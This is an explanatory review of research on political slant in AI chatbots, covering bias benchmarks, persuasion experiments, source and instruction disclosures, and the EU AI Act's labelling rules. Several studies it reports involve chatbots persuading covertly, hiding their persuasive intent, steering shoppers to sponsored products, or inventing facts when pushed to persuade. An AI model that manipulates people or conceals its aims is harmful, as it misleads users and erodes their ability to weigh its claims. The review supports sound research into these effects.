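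In the November 2025 results, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, gives 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Both models were tested without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before a user's request. Most of the gain came from political humour and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

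A model can score high and still give slanted answers to ordinary questions. For example, it could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty but favour abolition when somebody asks what the country should do. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test a few months after Hall's participants had rated Grok the most left-leaning model. The two tests may have used different versions of Grok, but even if the version was the same, the results don't contradict each other because the questions were different.

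Anthropic checked its grader against other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar test. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 also applied the test differently in places. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

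OpenAI's test is closer to declining to take a position, but it also penalises models for refusing to answer without a good reason. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 scores every answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
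- amplifying the user's political stance
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason.

By this measure, the GPT-5 models were about 30% less biased than OpenAI's earlier ones. They did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions affected the answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did. These scores don't cover the newer models OpenAI has since released.

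OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 200 were political, a rate of 0.01% overall would mean 2% of the political responses were biased. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that the company's researchers think the public probably perceives more bias than they measured.

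Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges. A model may miss a lean that it shares, and his research found that models' ratings of bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Even an accurate score might not persuade a public that distrusts the company. But Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with other judges.

The results of independent tests also depend on the instructions given to the models. The Washington Post checked how often models gave arguments from both sides. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. A LessWrong post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, repeated the test and got similar results for ChatGPT with the newspaper's instructions,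 which limited answers to 30 words. The share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without that limit and to 34% without any of the instructions. The word limit evidently made ChatGPT look more one-sided than it usually is, though Gemini's result suggests that a model can fit both sides into a short answer.

### A fixed text or a hidden author

The gun-regulation experiments changed the byline on the same article, and readers thought the author was less biased when the byline named an AI. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall hid the author and compared different texts, which may explain why these ratings seem to contradict that result.

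Invented ratings of perceived bias, from 1 to 7, show how both results can occur together:

| | Journalist's byline | AI byline |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced article | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| One-sided article | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The AI byline lowers perceived bias by 0.4 points for each article, but under either byline readers see the one-sided article as 1.6 points more biased than the balanced one. A label experiment compares bylines (the columns), while a blind rating compares articles (the rows). Participants in the blind studies knew that AI had written everything, so their ratings all belong in the right-hand column. Any belief they had that machines are objective did not stop them from seeing slant.

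The texts were also very different, since the gun-regulation article was balanced while chatbots sometimes answered political questions with a verdict. This alone may explain why participants complained about the chatbots.

Comparison may also be part of the explanation, since a second answer can include arguments that the first left out. If so, people will notice slant more easily when they see alternatives, and a reassuring byline will matter most when they see only one text, as they usually do with a news article or a chatbot's reply.

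Researchers have tested only parts of this account. Experiments with randomly assigned bylines have measured the effect of labels, with mixed results. The blind studies have shown that people see slant in anonymous answers. But none of these studies randomly assigned people to see the same answer either alone or beside another, so the effect of comparison is untested.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Stray and colleagues' participants saw only one answer per issue, yet they approved much less of answers that opposed their views, so people evidently don't need a comparison to notice such opposition. But on average, participants rated a one-sided answer that supported their own view as at least as fair as a balanced answer, with a difference of no more than 2%. They may have missed the slant, or noticed it and thought it justified.

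In Jia and Liu's experiment, each participant rated Trump headlines with different slants, which made comparison easy, and the algorithm's byline made almost no difference. This is consistent with the idea that comparison weakens a label's effect, but the headlines were so obviously slanted that readers might not have needed a label to judge them.

A direct test would give some readers one political answer and others the same answer next to a more balanced one, with a human or AI byline assigned at random. If comparison exposes slant, readers who see both answers should find the first more slanted than readers who see it alone. If comparison also makes readers rely less on the author's reputation, the byline should have a smaller effect on those who see both.

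## Whether seeming neutral makes a text more persuasive

The worry about neutral-seeming machine text has four steps: readers assume that a machine has no side, its text is slanted anyway, readers therefore don't give it less weight because of the slant, and so their views move further than the evidence warrants.

The first two steps hold some of the time. JAMIE's byline made an author seem less biased, though several other AI bylines did not, and some chatbots have shown a measurable slant on some tasks. The last two steps, which concern persuasion, have less support. People resist a chatbot more once they suspect it favours the other party. But there is little evidence that assumed neutrality gives a chatbot an advantage over a human, and in the longest test so far, a hidden slant on one issue barely changed people's views.

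### How much to subtract

Suppose a reader rates a proposed tram line at 50 on a scale from 0 (a terrible idea) to 100 (an excellent one). A report rates it at 60, but 6 of those points are slant, so an unslanted report would have said 54. If the reader gives the report as much weight as their earlier view, then:

new view = (earlier view + report − suspected slant) / 2

| Slant the reader suspects | New view | Error |
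|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 55 | 3 too high |
| 6 points | 52 | none |
| 12 points | 49 | 3 too low |

The reader who suspects no slant and the reader who suspects too much are equally wrong. The suspicious reader also moves in the wrong direction, liking the tram line less than before although the unslanted part of the report favoured it. A reader's error is always half the difference between the slant they suspect and the real one. Assuming neutrality is therefore harmless when a text has no slant, and a warning helps only if it brings the reader's suspicion closer to the real slant.

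This is a simplified version of Birnbaum and Stegner's formula, which describes how people corrected a car inspector's estimate for presumed bias. A reader can also discount a report by trusting all of it less. Someone who gave the report a fifth of the total weight instead of half would also end at 52, which happens to be right. But if the report were unslanted and said 54, the same person would move only to 50.8, and the right answer would still be 52.

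To correct for a source's bias, a reader needs to know which way the source leans. If a newspaper that campaigns against public transport rates a tram line at 60, the reader should add points rather than subtract them.

### Warning people about ChatGPT's politics

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people suspect it of political bias. In December 2025 and January 2026, they asked Americans to choose between opposing statements on six economic subjects. One statement in each pair was a view that academic economists consider a misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for citizens. The 2,144 people in the final sample each discussed one subject for three rounds with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them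 of the economists' view without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- no information
- a general notice that no AI system can be perfectly neutral
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's views
- the same kind of warning, with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

In the last group, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and saw a photograph of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

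Among participants who saw no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter warning and by 0.86 after the one about Altman. The shorter warning reduced persuasion by 23% (uncertainty range 9% to 35%) and the one about Altman by 28% (16% to 40%). These ranges overlap so much that the details about Altman may have added nothing. The share of participants who gave up the misconception entirely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% after the one about Altman.

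The general notice made almost no difference. Participants learned from it that ChatGPT might be biased but not in which direction, so they didn't know which way to correct for the bias.

DiGiuseppe and Robison conclude that chatbots are persuasive partly because people perceive them as neutral. Their experiment supports this in a limited sense, because a chatbot persuades people less when they suspect it of bias. But the same is probably true of a human stranger. Most participants who saw no information had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, and people who chat to a stranger on a train may not have one about the stranger's. To show that machines benefit more than humans from seeming neutral, researchers would have to give the same warning about a human and find that it reduced persuasion less.

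The participants also had no way to know whether their warning was accurate. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true facts about Altman, but they told Democrats that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left, which could hardly both be right on the same question. Most measurements put ChatGPT left of centre by American standards, yet the stronger warning reduced persuasion at least as much among Democrats as among Republicans, so a warning did not have to be accurate to affect people.

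ChatGPT was also arguing for the economists' consensus. If the economists are right, the warning left about 12 more people in every 100 with misconceptions that were not fully corrected. These people resemble the reader who suspected 12 points of slant. But not every item is purely factual. On the budget question, the economists' position was that deficits are a tool and "not necessarily a problem", which is partly a judgement about what a government should do.

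### Arguing back

After the stronger warning, participants wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they had become more dismissive or had disengaged. To compare how participants argued, DiGiuseppe and Robison used another language model to compare pairs of transcripts and identify the more argumentative participant and the more dismissive one. Participants who just discounted ChatGPT would probably have put less effort into the conversation, writing shorter messages or brushing its arguments aside.

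DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments that protect their own side. Another of their results also fits poorly with the idea that readers subtract a source's known bias. The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not a participant's misconception matched their party's policy. If readers subtracted bias, a Republican who supports rent control and has been warned that ChatGPT leans left should find its case against rent control more convincing, because rent control is more popular on the left.

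Motivated reasoning is not the only possible explanation. A reader who discounts everything a suspect source writes would also ignore the direction of its bias. Arguing back can also be sensible, since a careful reader who suspects slant ought to ask for evidence. If partisan loyalty were the cause, the warnings should have worked best on strong partisans and on people who dislike the other party most. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference for either group, though detecting such differences takes a larger sample than detecting the main effect.

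### The same chatbot as an expert, a machine or a stranger

If assumed neutrality made machines more persuasive, the same arguments should persuade people more when they think the arguments come from a machine. *Artificial Influence?* (Goel, Bergeron and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Everyone in the treated groups talked with ChatGPT for up to five rounds, but some thought it was an expert and others thought it was a fellow participant who disagreed with them.

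The conversations made people less certain of their beliefs whether the other party was labeled as ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow participant, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) reports two exceptions: Republicans' beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. The expert label was significantly more persuasive than the fellow participant label, but the ChatGPT label was not. This counts somewhat against the idea that seeming neutral persuades people, because the fellow participant openly took the other side. The expert's advantage suggests that people responded more to apparent knowledge than to apparent impartiality.

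Goel and colleagues also asked participants how objective they thought AI was. People who considered it more objective were not measurably more persuaded by it. But the researchers measured this belief without changing it, so other differences between people could have hidden its effect. For example, people who think AI is objective may already use it to check facts, so the false beliefs they still hold may be unusually hard to change. DiGiuseppe and Robison designed their experiment partly to avoid this problem.

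The two results are compatible. People may trust a chatbot about as much as any stranger by default, then trust it less when they hear that it favours their opponents. Goel anticipated something similar in 2025, writing that AI's influence could weaken if public trust in it declined, as has happened to experts in polarised debates.

Other labeling experiments had similar results. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin and colleagues had an AI argue with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs. The conversations reduced people's confidence in these beliefs about equally whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports no significant difference in persuasiveness between written policy arguments labeled as AI-generated,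 labeled as human-written, or left unlabeled.

People often persuade about as well as machines do. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions about policies such as a tax on fatty food. Participants then discussed the questions on Telegram or read short paragraphs about them, knowing whether the messages or paragraphs came from a person or a GPT-4 bot. They changed 19.2% of their answers after talking with a bot and 23.6% after talking with a person. For paragraphs, the figures were 18.4% for bots and 21.2% for people.

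Each group had only 50 participants, so these small gaps could be due to chance. The bot and the people also made different arguments, and the bot's apparent neutrality could have made up for weaker arguments on its part. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a review of experiments on politics, marketing and health, found that language models frequently matched human persuaders and sometimes outdid them.

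*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a record of helpful advice made language models more persuasive but did not do the same for human advisers, so machines may gain an advantage over time. This is trust in a machine's competence, which people can have without thinking it neutral. It could still make slanted text more persuasive, since users may carry the trust they gained from good recipes and working code into a conversation about taxes.

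### Deliberately slanted advice

Some researchers have built a slant into a model to see whether people notice it and whether noticing makes them harder to persuade. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or no particular instructions. Participants discussed obscure subjects with it, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They also played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare.

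The model's slant influenced participants in both tasks, often against their own politics. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

In Fisher and colleagues' slanted groups, 54% of participants recognised that the model was biased, but the slant influenced them about as much as it influenced those who missed it. At face value, this means that assuming neutrality isn't the only reason people fail to discount slanted advice. But the groups were small, and the study did not randomise who noticed the bias. Those who noticed may have received the most forceful arguments, which could have both persuaded them more and revealed the slant. This would hide any discount they applied.

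The slant came mostly from emphasis. All versions of the model used similar persuasive techniques, but the conservative one wrote more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. A mayor should care about both, so a participant could agree with every sentence and still get lopsided advice.

On the two subjects that liberals tend to support, even the model without a slant shifted members of both parties in the liberal direction, although it had declined to take a position on 76% of the items in a political questionnaire. The model may have had a hidden lean, or the participants may have liked these unfamiliar policies once they learned what they were. A change of opinion after a conversation does not by itself show whether slant or information caused it.

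In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues describe two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays while a language model suggested phrases that favoured one side. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Showing people a list of the same arguments before they wrote had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions.

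Most users called the slanted assistant reasonable and balanced, which fits the argument from assumed neutrality. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others right after. The suggestions still shifted opinions in both groups as much as before. If people had followed the suggestions because they thought them neutral, the warning should have reduced that shift, provided they believed it.

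The likely reason is that autocomplete influences people through what they write rather than by convincing them, so they don't need to trust the assistant. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or that writing makes one side's arguments easier to recall. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants, by contrast, had a visible opponent, and a warning that named their political rivals gave them a reason to argue.

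Warnings can also fail with ordinary articles. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried to lower people's trust in AI before they read a biased AI-written article. Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?* reports that such articles are likely to influence people even if they know AI wrote them or have been reminded not to trust the source.

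### AI ratings of political news

Another kind of experiment tests whether people accept a machine's judgment of other texts. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines each. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's accuracy. A second saw ratings of political bias from GroundNews, a service that classifies news coverage, and a third saw those ratings reversed. The rest saw no rating.

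ChatGPT's assessments raised the perceived accuracy of headlines by similar amounts whether the headlines favoured or opposed a participant's side. GroundNews's ratings were effective on headlines that favoured a participant's side, but participants discounted them on headlines that opposed it. Hoq and colleagues take this as a sign that people see ChatGPT as more neutral.

However, the two services provided different information. ChatGPT gave a verdict such as "accurate" or "unverified", while GroundNews indicated a political lean, which could easily make people think about political sides. The researchers could have separated the effect of the source from that of the message by attributing the same verdict to ChatGPT for some participants and to GroundNews for others. In another of their analyses, participants' reactions did depend on whether the headline suited their politics when ChatGPT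 called it accurate or inaccurate.

Despite the paper's title, GroundNews had a larger average effect than ChatGPT on perceived accuracy, though ChatGPT had a larger effect on willingness to share. *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found in an exploratory analysis that an AI's verdict influenced people more than an expert's, and that wrong verdicts misled them. An AI's judgment of news can therefore influence people, but it is not clear that a reputation for neutrality is the reason.

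### The supply of facts

The main rival to perceived neutrality as an explanation for AI persuasion is that chatbots produce many relevant facts quickly. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models, under different instructions, on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Long conversations with a lot of information changed opinions most. A general belief that machines are neutral would help every model alike, so it cannot explain why some models persuaded more than others.

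Earlier experiments had shown that talking with an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories, but the participants thought they were dealing with a neutral system. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested possible causes of the effect by removing them one at a time. One group was told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Other groups received replies half as long, or replies from an AI instructed to inform instead of persuade. None of these changes substantially weakened the effect, but forbidding the AI to use evidence and reasoning did.

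This counts against the idea that an AI must seem neutral to persuade, but it doesn't rule out that seeming neutral helps somewhat. Costello and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a halving of the effect, and only 132 people received the notice about persuasion. They could easily have missed a drop of 28%, like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found. A wish to persuade is also different from a bias. A doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking has an obvious aim, but that gives the patient no reason to discount the advice. People may see a political campaign's chatbot differently. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that revealing such a chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect.

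The number of facts doesn't fully explain the persuasion either, since replies half as long worked nearly as well, and so did a single tailored message in Costello and colleagues' second experiment. A few facts that answer a person's own reasons may account for most of the effect. The explanations can also work together, because a reader has to trust a fact before it can change their mind, and suspicion makes that trust less likely.

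A chatbot that persuades with facts can mislead people even when they know its politics. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes David Rand, one of the researchers behind the 19-model study, as saying that the most persuasive version shifted opposition voters by 25 percentage points. More persuasive models gave less accurate information. Rand suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

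Suppose invented facts raise the report on the tram line from 60 to 70. A reader who correctly subtracts 6 points for the author's known political slant, but doesn't spot the inventions, moves to 57, though the evidence still warrants only 52. This reader is more wrong than the one in the first example, who assumed neutrality.

### How far views should have moved

The invented example has a right answer, but most real experiments use questions without one, such as what share of a city's budget should go to veterans. They can measure how far opinions moved, but not whether they moved too far. The experiments on conspiracy theories are an exception, and those on economic misconceptions more or less are too. In both cases, the chatbots moved people towards the better-supported view.

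*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard for judging how chatbots influence opinion. It uses deliberative opinion polls, which record how people's opinions change after they study a policy and discuss it with one another. The paper compares those changes with the changes among 4,088 Americans who discussed 65 policy proposals with language models. If discussion with other citizens makes people slightly more favourable to a policy, a chatbot that makes them far more favourable has probably influenced them too much. The benchmark depends on the quality of the deliberation, though. If a poll's briefing leaves out an awkward fact, a chatbot that mentions it could look biased.

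### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers assigned people a subject to discuss. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead let 3,160 American voters use a chatbot for their own purposes. After giving them four weeks to get used to it, the researchers secretly changed its instructions for some of them. For eight weeks, it argued against these users' positions on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

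The change shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Some of the other participants had used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which shifted their opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The slanted chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Among users who did see one, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

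Participants also rated how biased their chatbot seemed. The slanted chatbot scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than the unmodified one, and the openly persuasive conversation scored 1.28 standard deviations higher than a chat about autumn. The conversation that seemed far more biased was also far more persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest it might have persuaded people even more if it had seemed fair, but a sustained argument evidently mattered more than an appearance of neutrality.

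The experiment may understate what a lasting slant could do. It covered one issue and gave the chatbot restrained instructions, whereas a chatbot's usual lean can affect answers on many subjects for years. It may also overstate the effect, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few people have firm views. Velez and colleagues point out that even a small shift could matter in a close election. A company that wanted a larger shift would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder. It could lose customers by doing so, since even with restrained instructions, users became less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it.

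## What a disclosure should tell the reader

Readers can correct for a text's slant only if they know something about how the text came about. A publisher or an AI company could disclose four things, each of which could correct a different false belief:

| Disclosure | False belief it could correct |
|---|---|
| That a machine wrote the text | A person wrote it |
| Which sources the machine used | The text draws on a fair range of reliable sources |
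| What instructions the machine had | Nobody was trying to persuade the reader |
| How the machine's texts usually lean | The machine usually favours no side |

Suppose a group that opposes a new tram line has a chatbot write an article about it. A reader told only that a machine wrote the article may conclude that the author has no side and trust it more. A list of sources would help if it showed that every figure came from the group. Disclosing the instructions would help most, because the reader would learn that the group had asked for a case against the tram line. Knowing the chatbot's usual lean would help little here, since instructions can easily outweigh it. It would help more if the reader had asked the chatbot directly whether the tram line was a good idea.

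### Labels that name AI as the author

In two large experiments, AI labels made no measurable difference to how persuasive messages were. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues had GPT-4o write messages supporting four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one message. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

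The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that average by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief in the label can't explain the small difference.

The label also gave many participants new information. Without a label, only 31% thought AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had and the rest were unsure. Correcting a false belief about the author evidently did little to change how persuasive the message was. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual arguments seem credible whoever makes them. The word "expert" may also have reassured people who would have distrusted an ordinary chatbot.

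The AI label did slightly worse than the human one, by 1.04 points, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Among older participants, the gap was 3.13 points. Party, education, experience with AI and knowledge of the policy made no such difference.

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position. Support for that position rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. With or without the label, 98–99% of participants knew they were talking to an AI, so there was almost no false belief for it to correct. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

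Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, report a more worrying result from China, where the law also requires AI labels. They had GPT-4 write eight posts about food and disease in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated false rumours. In spring 2024, 433 people rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5. A red AI label appeared on posts chosen at random.

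The label was meant to make people more careful, but it lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.71. Without labels, participants rated true posts an average of 0.84 points above false ones, but with labels they rated the false posts 0.09 points higher, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the machine heuristic was responsible. They think readers took the false claims for objective facts because a machine had produced them, while the true posts lost the authority of a human expert. They did not measure whether readers held that belief, but one of their results fits the explanation. The label raised the credibility of false posts about food by 1.42 points among people with relatively favourable views of AI, and by only 0.69 among people with relatively unfavourable ones. But people's views of AI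 made no significant difference to the label's effect on false posts about disease.

The label's wording may also have contributed, because it described the content as "detected" as AI-generated, and some readers may have assumed that whoever ran the detector had checked the facts too. Participants were mostly young and well educated, and they rated health claims instead of political arguments, so the result may not carry over to slanted news. Gallegos and colleagues found no effect on perceived accuracy, but they had corrected the factual errors in their messages, so they couldn't test whether a label makes false claims more believable.

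An AI label can also mislead readers about how much the machine did. Altay and Gilardi (2024, cited in Lin and Zhang) found that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by humans, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. A newspaper that used a program only to shorten a reporter's headline would mislead these readers by labelling it "AI-generated". "A reporter wrote this headline and AI shortened it" would be more accurate.

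### Listing the sources

A list of sources can restore some of the trust that an article loses when it carries an AI label. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon gave 1,483 Americans each one of three articles written by a commercial AI system. The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the president's son, and were attributed to an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. The researchers randomly varied whether readers saw an AI label and whether the article ended with links to the news reports it was based on.

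The AI label lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, mainly among readers who saw no list of sources. The drop was largest among people who already trusted the news, and it appeared only among those who knew more about how journalists work. Learning that the outlet used AI did not raise trust in it among people with little trust in the news, although they had the most reason to welcome an alternative to journalists.

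The label had no significant effect on how fair or accurate readers found the article. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that an AI label makes news look more neutral, though the name "Intelligent Press" may have led some readers who saw no label to suspect that AI was involved.

Restoring trust is useful only if the article deserves it. A list of sources may reassure readers just by being there, even if they never open a link. When ChatGPT linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a reader could see the source and still mistake a partisan site for a local newspaper. A more useful list would also state who runs each site. Toff and Simon suggest testing lists that include partisan outlets, which would show whether readers respond to the sources themselves or only to the presence of a list.

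A list of sources also can't show which ones a program ignored. If a program reads six reports on a tram line and uses only the three that favour the line, an accurate list of those three looks like ordinary good practice. When a chatbot answers from its training instead of searching the web, it may have no particular source to list.

More than 80% of Toff and Simon's participants wanted news organisations to tell readers when they use AI. Of these, 78% wanted a note explaining how. Yet an outlet that gave them only a bare label would lose some of their trust. Toff and Simon call this a dilemma, because outlets that hide their use of AI avoid that loss. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure by law, which would at least subject every outlet that complies to the same loss of trust.

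### Revealing the instructions

Disclosing the chatbot's instructions had a much larger effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A third of participants saw the same AI label on a card that also quoted the campaign's instructions to the chatbot. The campaign had instructed it to argue for a particular position, to try to persuade participants with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

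| What participants saw | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimated effect of adding the instructions was 6.83 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4. Participants who saw the instructions also mentally argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

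It is unclear which part of the card mattered. Everyone already knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they could all suspect it of trying to persuade them. The card added the exact position, the method and the order to conceal the aim. That order may account for much of the card's effect, since people tend to dislike secrecy even when the arguments are sound. If so, a campaign that had not ordered concealment would lose less than half of its chatbot's effect by disclosing its instructions. Researchers could test this by showing some people the same card without the line about concealment.

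Halving persuasion is not necessarily an improvement. People who moved only 6.3 points may have learned too little from the chatbot's facts if those were correct and representative, or may still have moved too far if it had picked only the convenient ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far opinions moved, but their questions had no correct answers to compare those opinions with. They also chose issues on which a similar chatbot had already proved persuasive, so the effect would probably be smaller on issues where people are harder to move.

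The timing of the disclosure also seems important. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. When participants learned of the persuasive intent afterwards, most kept their choice, and the sponsored products lost only about 5 percentage points. The loss was almost the same among people who had seen prominent sponsorship labels throughout. Even with those labels, only about 35% of people detected the bias, compared with 9.5% when the chatbot was told to hide its intent. A label that identifies a sponsor is evidently easier to overlook than a card that quotes the sales plan, though choosing a product is different from forming a view on a policy.

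Few campaigns will publish their instructions voluntarily. Participants who read them thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label alone had neither effect. A campaign could also publish harmless instructions and use different ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to auditors.

### What European law requires

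Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, mainly requires organisations to disclose that a machine is involved. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the maker of a chatbot must ensure that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health, the environment and consumer safety, must label it. Breaking the rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

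Makers of AI systems must also mark the systems' output in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This marking can help a researcher or a platform trace a text, but it doesn't inform anyone who just reads it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the EU's code of practice doesn't require makers to watermark texts shorter than about 150 words. This exemption would cover many social media posts.

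The exceptions for published text are broad. A publisher needs no label if somebody has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) says the reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough, and the exception lapses if an AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. The identity and contact details of whoever is responsible must be easy to find.

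A few of the guidelines' examples show where the line falls:

- A newspaper website must label an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, unless an editor has reviewed it.
- An unreviewed, self-published AI book about climate change needs a label.
- A chatbot's news summary needs no such label if only the user who asked for it can see it, although the chatbot itself must still identify itself as AI.
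- AI-written fantasy novels are exempt.

Review is a sensible test of whether somebody has checked a text, but a poor test of whether it is slanted. If a program writes an employment report that lists only the good months, an editor who confirms every figure can publish it without a label, while a balanced report that nobody checked would need one. Readers who come to expect labels on AI text may also assume that a journalist wrote the unlabelled report, and so be misled about its author as well as its subject.

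The Commission also describes the purpose of the rules in two ways. According to the guidelines, telling people that they are talking to an AI helps them avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust. The code of practice for labelling AI content, which the European Commission (2026) published in June, describes the labels on published text as a safeguard "not aimed at" informing people about trustworthiness. The two statements concern different duties, so they don't strictly conflict, but the code's modest aim is easier to defend. Knowing that a machine is involved helps people adjust their trust only if their beliefs about machines are roughly right, and somebody who thinks machines are impartial may adjust in the wrong direction.

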